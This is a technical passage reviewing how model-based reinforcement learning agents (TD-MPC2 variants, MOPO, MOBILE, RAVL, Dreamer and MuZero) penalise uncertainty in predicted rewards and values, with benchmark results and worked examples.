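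Averaging over several horizons barely changes this. The agent in *EfficientTDMPC*, Thomas Evers's June 2026 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, looks six steps ahead and averages the scores it would get by stopping after each step. In the example above, the value head still supplies 96.6 per cent of the average.

These shares describe only the size of the score. The planner can exploit value errors, like reward errors, only where the errors differ between plans.

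### Whether a reward penalty reaches the value head

A value head learns to predict the rewards in its training targets, so its estimate includes a penalty only if those rewards do. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per step. If the value head trains on penalised rewards, the learned value falls by $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, and the plan's score drops from 100 to 90. If the penalty is applied only during planning, the score drops to 99.7.

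Penalising rewards in imagined rollouts lowers the value head's estimates in MOPO, and would do the same in Dreamer. Both agents also learn from recorded rewards without a penalty, but the penalty should be small on recorded data anyway.

TD-MPC2 is different. As *EfficientTDMPC* sets out, its value target is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\min_{j\in I}Q_j(z_{t+1},a'_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the recorded reward, $z_{t+1}$ encodes the next state that the agent really observed, $a'_{t+1}$ is an action from the current policy, and $I$ is a random pair of value heads. The reward head does not appear in this target, so no penalty on its output can reach the value.

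Two successors of TD-MPC2 again use the reward head in their value targets. BMPC (Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control, 2025) takes a recorded state, samples an action from its current policy, and builds the target from the predicted reward and the value of the predicted next state. PL-MPC, from *Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026), uses three-step targets. In a recorded sequence of three steps, the target for the first state uses three observed rewards, the target for the second uses two observed and one predicted, and the target for the third uses one observed and two predicted.

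| Agent | Rewards in the value target | Would a penalty on predicted rewards change the learned value? |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalised imagined rewards, some recorded ones | Yes |
| Dreamer with a penalty in imagination | Mainly penalised imagined rewards | Yes |
| BMPC | One predicted reward | Yes, if the penalty also applies in training |
| PL-MPC | Two-thirds recorded, one-third predicted | Partly, if the penalty also applies in training |
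| MuZero | Recorded rewards, then sometimes a later search value | Only through the search value |
| TD-MPC2 | One recorded reward | No |

### States at the edge of reach

Penalising the targets does not help at states where the value head is never trained. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that MOPO and related methods create such states by keeping imagined rollouts short.

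These agents start each rollout from a state in the dataset and stop after $k$ steps, often one or five. Every imagined step from $s$ to $s'$ updates the value at $s$, using the current value at $s'$ as part of the target. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it in exactly $k$ steps but no policy can reach it sooner. Such a state appears only as $s'$, at the end of a rollout. The agent uses its value in targets but never tries an action there, so no reward can correct a wrong estimate.

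The error then spreads backwards. If the value of the last state is wrong by $\epsilon$, the update adds an error of $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ at step $t$. With $k=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, 96 per cent of the error reaches the state after the first step. The policy also learns to move towards whichever of these states has the most overestimated value.

To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and kept the short rollouts. Penalties based on model uncertainty are then zero, so all the methods that rely on them become the same unpenalised algorithm. The simulator also supplied the true rewards, so disagreement within an ensemble of reward heads would have been zero too.

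The table compares that algorithm with RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), which Sims and colleagues propose as a remedy. The learned-model columns use the dynamics penalty from MOBILE, a strong offline method from 2023.

| D4RL dataset | Dynamics penalty, learned model | Dynamics penalty, true simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
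| hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average of nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

A perfect model made the penalised method much worse on most datasets, though it did little harm on two of the three halfcheetah ones.

Errors in the predicted rewards also seem too small to explain the size of the value estimates. On walker2d medium-expert, an agent with a learned model and no penalty reached value estimates above $10^{10}$. At a discount of 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards.

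In a simpler test, an agent moved around a two-dimensional space using the true dynamics, with 10-step rollouts instead of the full 30-step episodes. It improved at first, then began to ignore the reward and head for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When Sims and colleagues inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

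### An ensemble of value heads

RAVL drops the dynamics penalty and trains $N$ value heads, usually 10, towards a target that uses the lowest of their estimates:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',\pi(s')).$$

Training brings the heads' value estimates closer together at states that rollouts visit early. It doesn't do this at edge-of-reach states, so the estimates there remain spread out and their minimum is low. In the plane experiment, the heads disagreed far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere.

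All the heads train towards the same target, so they share any error in it. RAVL counteracts this with an extra training term that keeps the heads diverse. Sims and colleagues tuned the term's weight separately for each dataset.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* concludes that dynamics penalties have mostly worked by accident, because uncertain dynamics and edge-of-reach states both tend to lie far from the data. The results with the true simulator support this for D4RL, where learned models are accurate over short rollouts. But the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's value heads was only 0.27 to 0.49 on the three datasets tested. On a benchmark with image observations, RAVL kept a dynamics penalty alongside the value ensemble because removing the penalty lowered performance, so an agent with a poor model probably needs both.

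Longer rollouts should also reduce the problem, because they let the agent act in more of the states whose values it uses. Consistent with this, NEUBAY's value estimates rose far above its real returns when its designers shortened its rollouts.

### MOBILE: disagreement about the value target

MOBILE (Model-Bellman inconsistency), introduced by Sun, Zhang and colleagues in 2023, uses an ensemble of dynamics models to measure uncertainty in the value target. For each state and action, every model predicts a next state, and the value function evaluates each prediction. This gives one value target per model, and MOBILE subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of these targets from the target it trains on.

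Suppose two models predict that a robot's foot will land in places 10 centimetres apart. If both places have a value of 50, the targets are equal and the penalty is zero, whereas a penalty on state disagreement would lower the score unnecessarily. If one place is instead the edge of a step, with a value of 30, the standard deviation of the two values is 10, which discounting reduces to 9.9 in the targets. MOBILE therefore penalises uncertainty about the dynamics in proportion to its effect on the estimated return.

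The penalty enters the value target directly, so it accumulates in the values of earlier states. However, it measures disagreement between dynamics models, not between value functions. If every model predicts the same next state and that state's value is far too high, all the targets are too high by the same amount and the penalty is zero. Using the true simulator creates this situation, which explains why MOBILE's average fell from 96.7 to 38.5.

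### Why TD-MPC2 overrates its own policy

Large errors persist in TD-MPC2's value estimates, even though it usually learns online and could in principle visit the states it overrates and correct their values. In *TD-M(PC)$^2$*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared these estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the policy network acted without the planner.

| Task | Dimensions of the action | Overestimate |
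|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding task | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The lower-of-two rule in TD-MPC2's targets is too weak to prevent this. Lin and colleagues trace the problem to a mismatch between two policies. The agent carries out the planner's actions, so the recorded data show what the planner does. But the value head estimates the return of the policy network, whose preferred actions may be absent from the data. If the value head overestimates one of those actions, the agent may never try it, leaving the error uncorrected.

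They illustrate this with a small graph that has two end states, one of them overrated. From the left-hand start, a planner that looks one step ahead finds a reward of 10, takes the right path and never visits the overrated end state. The error therefore remains, and from the right-hand start it leads the planner to the worse end state. An agent that followed only its value estimates would have gone to the overrated state at once and corrected the error.

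Planning does offer some protection. In a bound that Lin and colleagues take from earlier work, a planner with horizon $H$ loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\Big[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\xi\Big]$$

compared with the optimal policy. Here $C$ covers errors in the dynamics, $\epsilon_p$ is the amount by which the planner misses the best plan, and $\xi$ is the value head's largest error. At $\gamma=0.99$, the coefficient of $\xi$ is 198 for one-step planning and about 65 for three-step planning. A threefold reduction is of little use when the value is 20 times too high.

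Their proof leaves out reward errors on the grounds that the reward function is usually known during training, but TD-MPC2 plans with a learned reward head. If that head is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ at each step, the same argument adds $\epsilon_R(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$ inside the brackets. This increases the bound by $2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$ for any planning horizon, or $200\,\epsilon_R$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

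The remedy in TD-M(PC)² keeps the policy network close to the planner. The agent stores the planner's action distribution $\mu$ with each recorded step and trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+\beta\log\mu(a\mid s)\big].$$

The $\alpha$ term keeps the policy's choices varied, and the $\beta$ term penalises actions that the planner would be unlikely to take. The value targets then mostly involve actions that resemble those in the data. Implementing this takes fewer than ten lines of code and doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty.

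The overestimation shrank greatly on all four tasks. The average return more than doubled on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for the 61-dimensional humanoid, but rose only slightly on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which simulates bodies such as dogs and simpler humanoids. A variant that trained the policy only to imitate the planner, without using the value head, did nearly as well on the two tasks where Lin and colleagues tried it. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding untried actions.

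### Penalties on the terminal value while planning

A designer can also subtract disagreement between value heads from the terminal value of each plan. PL-MPC adds this to TD-M(PC)². If $u$ is the standard deviation of the value heads at the end of a plan, Boyalakuntla and colleagues subtract

$$0.5\,\sigma\!\Big(\frac{u-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\Big)\,u,$$

where $\sigma(\cdot)$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ are running estimates of the mean and spread of recent disagreement. At an average level of disagreement the planner subtracts a quarter of a standard deviation, and it never subtracts more than half. The penalty affects the choice of plan but not the value targets.

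On two hard HumanoidBench tasks, removing the penalty lowered the average return from 466 to 296 (hurdles) and from 387 to 206 (balancing). The success rate fell from 19 per cent to zero on both. These averages come from three training runs, with standard deviations of 200 and 255. On hurdles, the best run with the penalty succeeded 58 per cent of the time, so the other two must have almost always failed. The penalty may have helped, but one lucky run could account for much of the difference.

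Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, penalise value disagreement at every planned step as well as at the end. Their planner improves a handful of plans by gradient ascent, and at each step it subtracts

$$0.01\times\operatorname{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)\times\operatorname{std}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M).$$

Multiplying by the mean is meant to adapt the penalty to the scale of each task. The planner subtracts one standard deviation per step when the mean value is 100, and a tenth of one when it is 10. If the mean is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus for uncertainty, so the formula suits only tasks with positive returns. Each value estimate also already includes all later rewards, so the formula penalises uncertainty about the distant future repeatedly, four times in a three-step plan.

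### Pessimism when refreshing old targets

In *EfficientTDMPC*, Evers applies the penalty when producing training targets. His agent builds on BMPC, whose policy network learns to imitate the planner. Old planner decisions become outdated as the agent improves, so BMPC regularly reruns the planner on recorded states and stores the new decisions as policy targets, a step called reanalyse. The agent never acts on these new decisions, so their errors can remain uncorrected, much as in TD-MPC2.

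Evers's agent has four dynamics heads and two value heads, which give eight estimates of each plan's return. During reanalyse it picks plans by

$$\hat Q-\beta\,\hat\sigma_{\hat Q},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the mean of the eight estimates and $\hat\sigma_{\hat Q}$ is the standard error of that mean. With eight estimates, the setting $\beta=10$ subtracts about 3.5 times their standard deviation. Evers notes that the formula understates the uncertainty, because the estimates share heads and so are not independent.

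The penalty affects the value head indirectly, without lowering the value targets. The policy learns to prefer actions for which the heads predict similar returns, and the value head then trains on those actions.

The agent has a single reward head, so the eight estimates can differ in their predicted rewards only because the dynamics heads predict different latent states. If the reward head overestimates the reward of a state that all four dynamics heads predict, the error adds nothing to the penalty.

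Evers tried $\beta$ at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 on one task from each group. Moderate pessimism clearly helped the humanoid with hands to walk. Results were mixed on a reaching task, and the larger penalties reduced the return for a running dog. He therefore used $\beta=10$ on HumanoidBench and no penalty on the DeepMind Control Suite. The May 2026 paper version of *EfficientTDMPC* describes the penalty as meant for tasks that can end early. A humanoid that falls loses all its later reward, which may be why overrating an action does more harm in such tasks.

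With this penalty and several other changes, the agent's final return on HumanoidBench averaged 1.58 times BMPC's, though the results varied widely by task. The agent scored 787 to BMPC's 116 on running, but 193 to 316 on stairs and 1,978 to 4,052 on reaching.

Evers also tested whether the agent should be pessimistic while acting, but adding the same penalty to the acting planner did not improve the return on four HumanoidBench tasks with five runs each. He argues that an agent that is still learning should act on its overestimates, because trying an overrated action produces the data that correct it. Reanalyse produces no such data, so optimism there only misleads the policy. The argument would not apply to an agent that has stopped learning, or to one for which the mistake would be too harmful.

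This result seems to conflict with the gains Boyalakuntla and colleagues report from penalising the acting planner. But PL-MPC has no pessimistic reanalyse, so its acting penalty may provide some of the caution that reanalyse otherwise would. Its penalty is also much smaller, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### Measuring how far a planner exploits its heads

Evers measured exploitation directly on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Using partly trained agents, he planned from 512 recorded states, once with a single dynamics head and a single value head, and once with the average over all the heads. He scored each plan with the single heads, with the average, and with three steps in the true simulator followed by the learned value. Each score was the predicted gain over the policy network's action.

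When plans were chosen with a single head, that head predicted very large gains for them. Their gains in the simulator were much smaller, and the plans were often worse than the policy's own actions. Plans chosen with the average across heads had smaller predicted gains but kept more of them in the simulator. Averaging therefore removed part of the exploitation without any penalty. Later experiments in the thesis support this, since adding dynamics heads to BMPC without a penalty improved learning, and the improvement grew with the number of heads.

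The simulator score replaces only three predicted steps with steps from the simulator, then relies on the learned value heads. At a discount of 0.99 and with constant rewards, those heads would still supply 97 per cent of the score. The test can therefore expose errors in the dynamics, the reward head and a single value head, but it would miss an overestimate that both value heads share.

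## Dreamer: uncertainty in imagined latent states

A penalty inside Dreamer's imagined rollouts affects both the critic and the actor, but it protects them only if estimated uncertainty is high where the predicted reward is wrong. The reward head scores latent states that the world model generated, and its prediction can be correct for a state that no longer matches the world.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated car that must stay out of a rectangular area. The training data did not cover the car entering that area. When the world model imagined the car driving in, the imagined car jumped to a safe position outside. A safety classifier for latent states would correctly label that position safe, even though the real car would be in the forbidden area. Better training labels would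 not help, because the classifier's label was correct for the state it was given.

A flawed model can also generate states that never occur in the environment. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) notes that the right reward for such states is unclear. The paper derives an error bound that includes the reward model's behaviour on generated states, and shows that accounting for this behaviour when learning rewards can greatly improve control. *Perception into Imagination* similarly trains the reward head on states rolled forward along recorded actions. But this works only if the model produces different latent states for situations with different rewards, such as a stumble that ends in a fall and one that doesn't.

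### Penalties for uncertain latent dynamics

Rafailov, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models*, extended MOPO's penalty to agents that see images. An ensemble of networks that predict whole images would need too much memory and computation, so their agent, LOMPO, trains $K$ transition models on one shared latent space. In imagination, each model predicts a next latent state $z_t^{(i)}$, and the rollout continues from one of them, $z_t$, picked at random. The penalised reward is

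$$\tilde r_t=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\hat r\big(z_t^{(i)},a_t\big)-\lambda\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\log \hat T_i(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big].$$

LOMPO's penalty measures disagreement about the dynamics. A single reward head scores all $K$ predicted states, and LOMPO averages these rewards and ignores their spread. For example, if three predicted states get rewards of 0, 0 and 3, the agent uses 1. The proof of a lower bound on the return follows MOPO's and likewise does not account for errors in the reward head. It also assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict the next one.

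LOMPO outscored a similar agent without the penalty on 9 of 11 simulated datasets. The gap was largest on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, where LOMPO scored between 83 and 96 and the other agent at most 5. Neither agent ever managed to open a door when trained only on expert recordings, although imitation scored 97.

Rafailov and colleagues also trained LOMPO to close a drawer with a real robot arm. The reward came from a classifier trained on 200 labelled images. In 24 of 25 attempts the arm hooked the handle and pushed, but it fully closed the drawer in only 19. The team suspects that the classifier mistook a slightly open drawer for a closed one. If so, the remaining failures came from the learned reward, which LOMPO's uncertainty penalty did not cover. Three other methods, none of which used such a penalty, never succeeded.

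Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, added a simpler penalty to DreamerV2:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{7}\big(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is network $k$'s prediction for the random part of the next latent state, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the seven predictions. This also measures dynamics disagreement. The table compares the agent, Offline DreamerV2, with imitation of the recorded actions, on a scale where 100 is the maximum return.

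| Dataset | Walker: Offline DreamerV2 | Walker: imitation | Cheetah: Offline DreamerV2 | Cheetah: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28.7 | 2.0 | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 56.5 | 16.5 | 61.6 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 34.1 | 40.9 | 17.2 | 51.6 |
| Medium-expert | 43.9 | 47.7 | 10.4 | 57.5 |
| Expert | 4.8 | 91.5 | 10.9 | 67.4 |

The agent learned well from poor but varied data and failed on expert data. On a humanoid, it scored no higher than 0.2 with any dataset.

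The penalty explains part of the failure on expert data. Lu and colleagues took walker models trained on different datasets and measured the penalty on 1,024 states from the random dataset. The model trained on expert data should have produced the largest penalties, because its training data contained nothing like these states, but its average was 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the models trained on medium and medium-expert data. Its penalty also varied less from state to state, so it did little to separate good plans from bad ones. One possible cause is that the ensemble predicts only the random part of the latent state, not the recurrent part.

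Even with the penalty, extending imagined rollouts from 5 steps to 15 lowered scores by 16 per cent on average, which the team attributes to model exploitation.

COPlanner uses its whole-plan penalty on dynamics disagreement to choose actions in imagined rollouts, so the policy trains on unmodified predicted rewards along paths where the models agree. Wang and colleagues report a 9.6 per cent improvement on visual control tasks. The agent also seeks out disagreement in the real environment, so pessimism accounts for only part of this gain.

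### What "Biased Dreams" found

All these methods assume that disagreement about the next latent state indicates how far an imagined rollout has departed from reality. Berger and colleagues tested this assumption in *Biased Dreams* (April 2026). They trained Dreamer's recurrent world model with five random seeds on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a cheetah run, making a one-legged robot hop and making a two-legged walker run. They used both the continuous latent states of the first Dreamer and the categorical ones of DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. They measured uncertainty as the spread among a separate ensemble of five networks' predictions of the next latent state.

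They then generated 50-step imagined rollouts from the states with the lowest and highest disagreement, with the trained policy choosing the actions. An extra decoder translated each latent state into body positions, and they ran the same actions in the simulator to find the actual positions. For comparison, they also made one-step predictions, using a real observation to correct the latent state before every step.

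The imagined body positions moved further and further from the simulated ones, but disagreement did not rise with the error. It stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, and it started high in rollouts from unfamiliar states but soon fell to the same low level.

This probably happens because the world model pulls rollouts towards latent states that were common in training. An ordinary ensemble, which predicted a robot's physical state directly, became unstable when it started from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement rose. Dreamer's model instead returned to a familiar pattern of movement that the real body was not making. The five networks had plenty of data on that pattern, so they agreed.

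Predicted rewards in imagined rollouts were systematically too high. One-step reward predictions from corrected states were accurate, so the overestimate came mainly from the imagined states. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states were mostly ones in which the agent was doing well, which would make sense for an agent that had been practising successfully. After training on random behaviour, the familiar states might have low rewards, and the same drift could make predictions too low.

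The evidence for the pull itself is qualitative and comes from two-dimensional projections of the latent states in the best run for each task. Berger and colleagues describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. All four tasks give frequent rewards, so the results may not apply to tasks with sparse rewards. The rollouts were also about three times as long as DreamerV3's, which gave errors more time to grow. The simulator replayed a fixed list of actions, but a deployed Dreamer observes each new state and can adjust its actions, so its real return would probably fall short of the prediction by less than the experiment suggests.

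### Why the penalty disappears

*Biased Dreams* did not train an agent with an uncertainty penalty, but its results imply that such a penalty would shrink while the model's predictions were still wrong. Suppose a robot stumbles in an imagined rollout and the model then predicts that it runs again, with a reward of 0.8 per step, when in reality it has fallen and receives no reward. Over the next 15 steps, the reward head overestimates the return by 12. If disagreement is 1 at the stumble and halves at every step, the total penalty at $\lambda=1$ is only about 2. Raising $\lambda$ to 6 would offset the error, but it would also subtract 12 from the return of an equally unfamiliar stretch that the model predicted correctly.

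An ensemble of reward heads would have the same weakness. The heads would all have trained on many examples of running, so they would agree on a high reward for the imagined running.

MOReL's hard stop would end the rollout when disagreement became high, before the model returned to familiar states. But in the rollouts that started from familiar states, the error grew without disagreement ever becoming high enough to trigger a stop.

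Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these latent models learn, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix the problem. They suggest restructuring the latent space or changing the training method, but have not tested whether either would fix it. They name Seyde and colleagues' LOVE and the 2026 paper *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* among the methods that depend on the assumption they question.

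### Carrying doubt along the rollout

One response is to remember earlier uncertainty. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, cite *Biased Dreams* for the point that a score for a single step ignores the steps before it. Their method, LucidWM, needs no ensemble. It interprets the outputs of the world model's transition head as amounts of evidence for each possible next state. If the total evidence is $S$, the doubt about that step is

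$$u=\frac{2}{2+S}.$$

With 198 units of evidence the doubt $u$ is 0.01, and with 2 units it is 0.5. An extra training term pushes the evidence towards zero where recorded experience doesn't support it. The trust in a step is roughly $1-u$, and the trust in a whole rollout is the product over its steps, so later steps cannot raise it after an earlier step has lowered it. Ten steps with a trust of 0.9 each give a rollout trust of about 0.35.

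This doubt concerns the dynamics, and LucidWM does not subtract it from the reward. During training, low trust makes the return depend less on later imagined steps and more on the critic's estimate for the next state. That state is also imagined, so the critic will still rate it highly if it wrongly looks familiar and good. Wen and colleagues prove that, for fixed levels of doubt, the critic converges to the policy's value inside the learned model, as it does in ordinary Dreamer training. The method can reduce errors before the critic converges, but it does not make the final value estimate pessimistic.

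Wen and colleagues propose choosing actions with a score that multiplies each predicted reward by the accumulated trust. This is pessimistic when rewards are positive but optimistic when they are negative. For example, a predicted reward of −10 becomes −5 when the accumulated trust is 0.5.

LucidWM's doubt does rise in unfamiliar situations. In 48 rollouts imagined with random actions, the median doubt exceeded 95 per cent of the doubt values on experienced states within ten steps. The same readout on an unmodified model did not change. But these rollouts moved away from the experienced states, whereas those in *Biased Dreams* followed a trained policy and drifted back towards familiar ones. The test therefore doesn't show whether LucidWM would detect that failure.

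Another test compared ways of discarding the least reliable fifth of imagined steps. On the cheetah task, discarding steps by accumulated trust removed 32 per cent of the prediction error, compared with 19 per cent when using the doubt of a single step. Much of this advantage comes from rollout length, since discarding the latest steps did about as well overall. Among steps at the same depth, using accumulated trust still removed up to 23 per cent of the error.

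After training, researchers repainted a dead end in a maze. In one pair of runs, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without this rule.

### Safety filters that use latent uncertainty

A filter can also check a policy's actions while a robot is running, without changing the policy or its rewards. Seo and colleagues built one called UNISafe. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the filter treats a transition as a failure if disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, even if the resulting state looks safe. For each state it computes a margin $\ell$, which is negative if a classifier predicts a failure or if $u>\epsilon$. It then learns a safety value inside the world model:

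$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\;\max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

If an action would lead to a state whose safety value is too low, a backup policy takes over.

Taking the minimum margin along a rollout prevents later safe-looking states from cancelling an earlier warning. If the margins are $1,-1,1,1$, their sum is positive, but their minimum is $-1$. In the car example, the filter would therefore flag entry into the forbidden area even though the imagined car escapes afterwards.

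UNISafe measures uncertainty about the transition, which helps it recognise unsafe states. In a test where the training data contained no failures, it recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 56 per cent for a filter that checked only whether the predicted latent state looked unusual.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. A DreamerV3 policy chose the actions, and each method ran from 1,000 starting positions.

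| Method | Success | Failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but failures remained common. It overrode about 38 per cent of the policy's actions, compared with 7 per cent for the filter without uncertainty.

The filter sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to limit the rate of false alarms. This guarantee applies to new trajectories that resemble the training data, and it does not limit how many dangerous, unfamiliar transitions the filter will miss. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations, where disagreement is low. UNISafe cannot compensate for the rollouts in *Biased Dreams* that produced no warning, because it can only retain warnings that occur.

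### How Dreamer 4 stays close to human behaviour

Instead of an uncertainty penalty, Dreamer 4 relies on the pull towards human play described earlier. Its imagined rollouts start from recorded situations, and the policy minimises

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\ln\pi(a\mid s)-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big].$$

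$D^+$ contains the imagined steps whose outcomes were better than the value head predicted, and $D^-$ contains those whose outcomes were worse. The first two terms make the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The last term pulls the policy towards $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, the frozen imitation policy. Hafner and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$.

If the policy always chooses an action that the imitation policy would choose half the time, the last term adds a penalty of $0.3\ln 2\approx0.2$. If the imitation policy would choose the action once in a hundred times, the penalty is about 1.4. The penalty doesn't depend on how well the world model predicts the action's effects, so it discourages reliable improvements that humans rarely tried and does little to discourage common actions whose effects the model gets wrong.

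Hafner and colleagues found that training in imagination improved on the imitation policy, especially for the harder items in Minecraft. They did not test how much the pull toward that policy contributed, since none of the six agents they compared trained in imagination without it.

The pull also applies to the policy's actions in an imagined state, not to whether that state is realistic. In Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, a human player placed a few blocks and the model soon generated large structures that the player had never built. An agent training in Oasis could be rewarded for finishing a building after a few ordinary, human-like actions, and the pull would barely penalise it.

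Dreamer 4's protection against such errors comes mainly from a more accurate world model. A human player could complete 14 of 16 building and interaction tasks inside it, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. Dreamer 4's model still makes mistakes about the player's inventory, where items are sometimes unclear or change over time. Those mistakes could affect the reward head, because many of the agent's goals are to obtain particular items.

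## MuZero: uncertainty inside tree search

MuZero's training doesn't tie its latent states to observations, so designers can't check them the way Berger and colleagues checked Dreamer's imagined states, with an extra decoder that translated those states into body positions. A designer who wants to penalise uncertainty therefore has to look for it mainly in the predicted rewards and values.

### What value equivalence requires

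MuZero is trained to achieve what Schrittwieser and colleagues call value equivalence, which means that a path from a given starting point should yield the same total reward in the model as in the environment. If the colour of a maze's walls never affects the reward, two mazes that differ only in wall colour can share a latent state.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give the formal definition, which comes from earlier work by Christopher Grimm and colleagues. A model is value-equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$ if, for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$ and $v$ in $\mathcal V$, it correctly predicts

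$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_j+\gamma^k v(s_k)\Big].$$

For large $k$ the last term vanishes, and the condition becomes that each policy in $\Pi$ has the same value in the model as in the real environment. If $\Pi$ contains all deterministic policies, perfect planning in the model finds an optimal policy. But MuZero trains on data from policies it has already run, so its model may be wrong about the values of other policies.

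Value equivalence also rules out the usual uncertainty estimate, which MOPO, MOReL and the offline versions of Dreamer base on predictions of the next state. Two separately trained MuZero models might represent the same position as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, yet both could predict every reward correctly. The distance between these vectors reflects a difference in coding and does not measure the models' uncertainty. Latent vectors are comparable only if the ensemble members share an encoder and train towards the same latent targets, as the dynamics heads in EfficientTDMPC do.

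Predicted rewards and values have the same units in every model, so their spread across models is meaningful. But the spread can miss unfamiliar states. In a game with sparse rewards, five models may all predict 0 for an unfamiliar corridor because 0 is nearly always the right answer.

### One simulation, and four places for a penalty

Each simulation in MuZero's search has three stages. In the selection stage, the search starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the action with the highest

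$$\bar Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N$ counts earlier visits, $P$ is the policy head's probability (the "prior"), and $c$ is about 1.25. $\bar Q$ is the average return of earlier simulations through that action, rescaled so that the lowest average in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1.

The search expands the tree at the first untried action, where the model predicts a reward, a new latent state, and that state's policy and value. During backup, the search adds the rewards along the path to the discounted value at its end, then includes this total in the average for each action on the path.

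A designer could subtract a penalty at any of these points:

- **The edge reward**, meaning the reward predicted for a step in the tree. Every later simulation through that step includes the penalty.
- **The leaf value**, at the end of the path. Only the simulation that created the leaf uses this value, so the penalty fades as the search adds positions beyond it.
- **The backed-up total**, which requires combining the uncertainties along the path.
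- **The selection rule**. The stored averages stay unpenalised, but the search visits uncertain branches less often. MuZero picks its move by visit counts, so this still changes its behaviour.

Where the search applies the uncertainty penalty can change which move it chooses. Suppose moves A and B have equal priors, there is no discounting, and each penalty is one standard deviation. Move A has a predicted reward of 4 with a standard deviation of 3, followed by a leaf value of 6 with a standard deviation of 4. Move B has a predicted reward of 3 with no uncertainty, followed by a leaf value of 6 with a standard deviation of 5.

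| Penalty | Score of A | Score of B | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | A |
| Edge reward only | 7 | 9 | B |
| Leaf value only | 6 | 4 | A |
| Edge reward and leaf value, separately | 3 | 4 | B |
| Backed-up total, independent errors | 5 | 4 | A |

The last two rows use the same uncertainties. If A's two errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Subtracting the two standard deviations separately lowers A's score by 7 points, which is right only if the reward and the value tend to be too high together.

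A penalty in the selection rule could use either formula, and the search would favour the same move as in the corresponding row. This would make the policy head pessimistic, because it learns from the visit counts, but not a value head that learns from search values, because the stored averages would remain 10 and 9.

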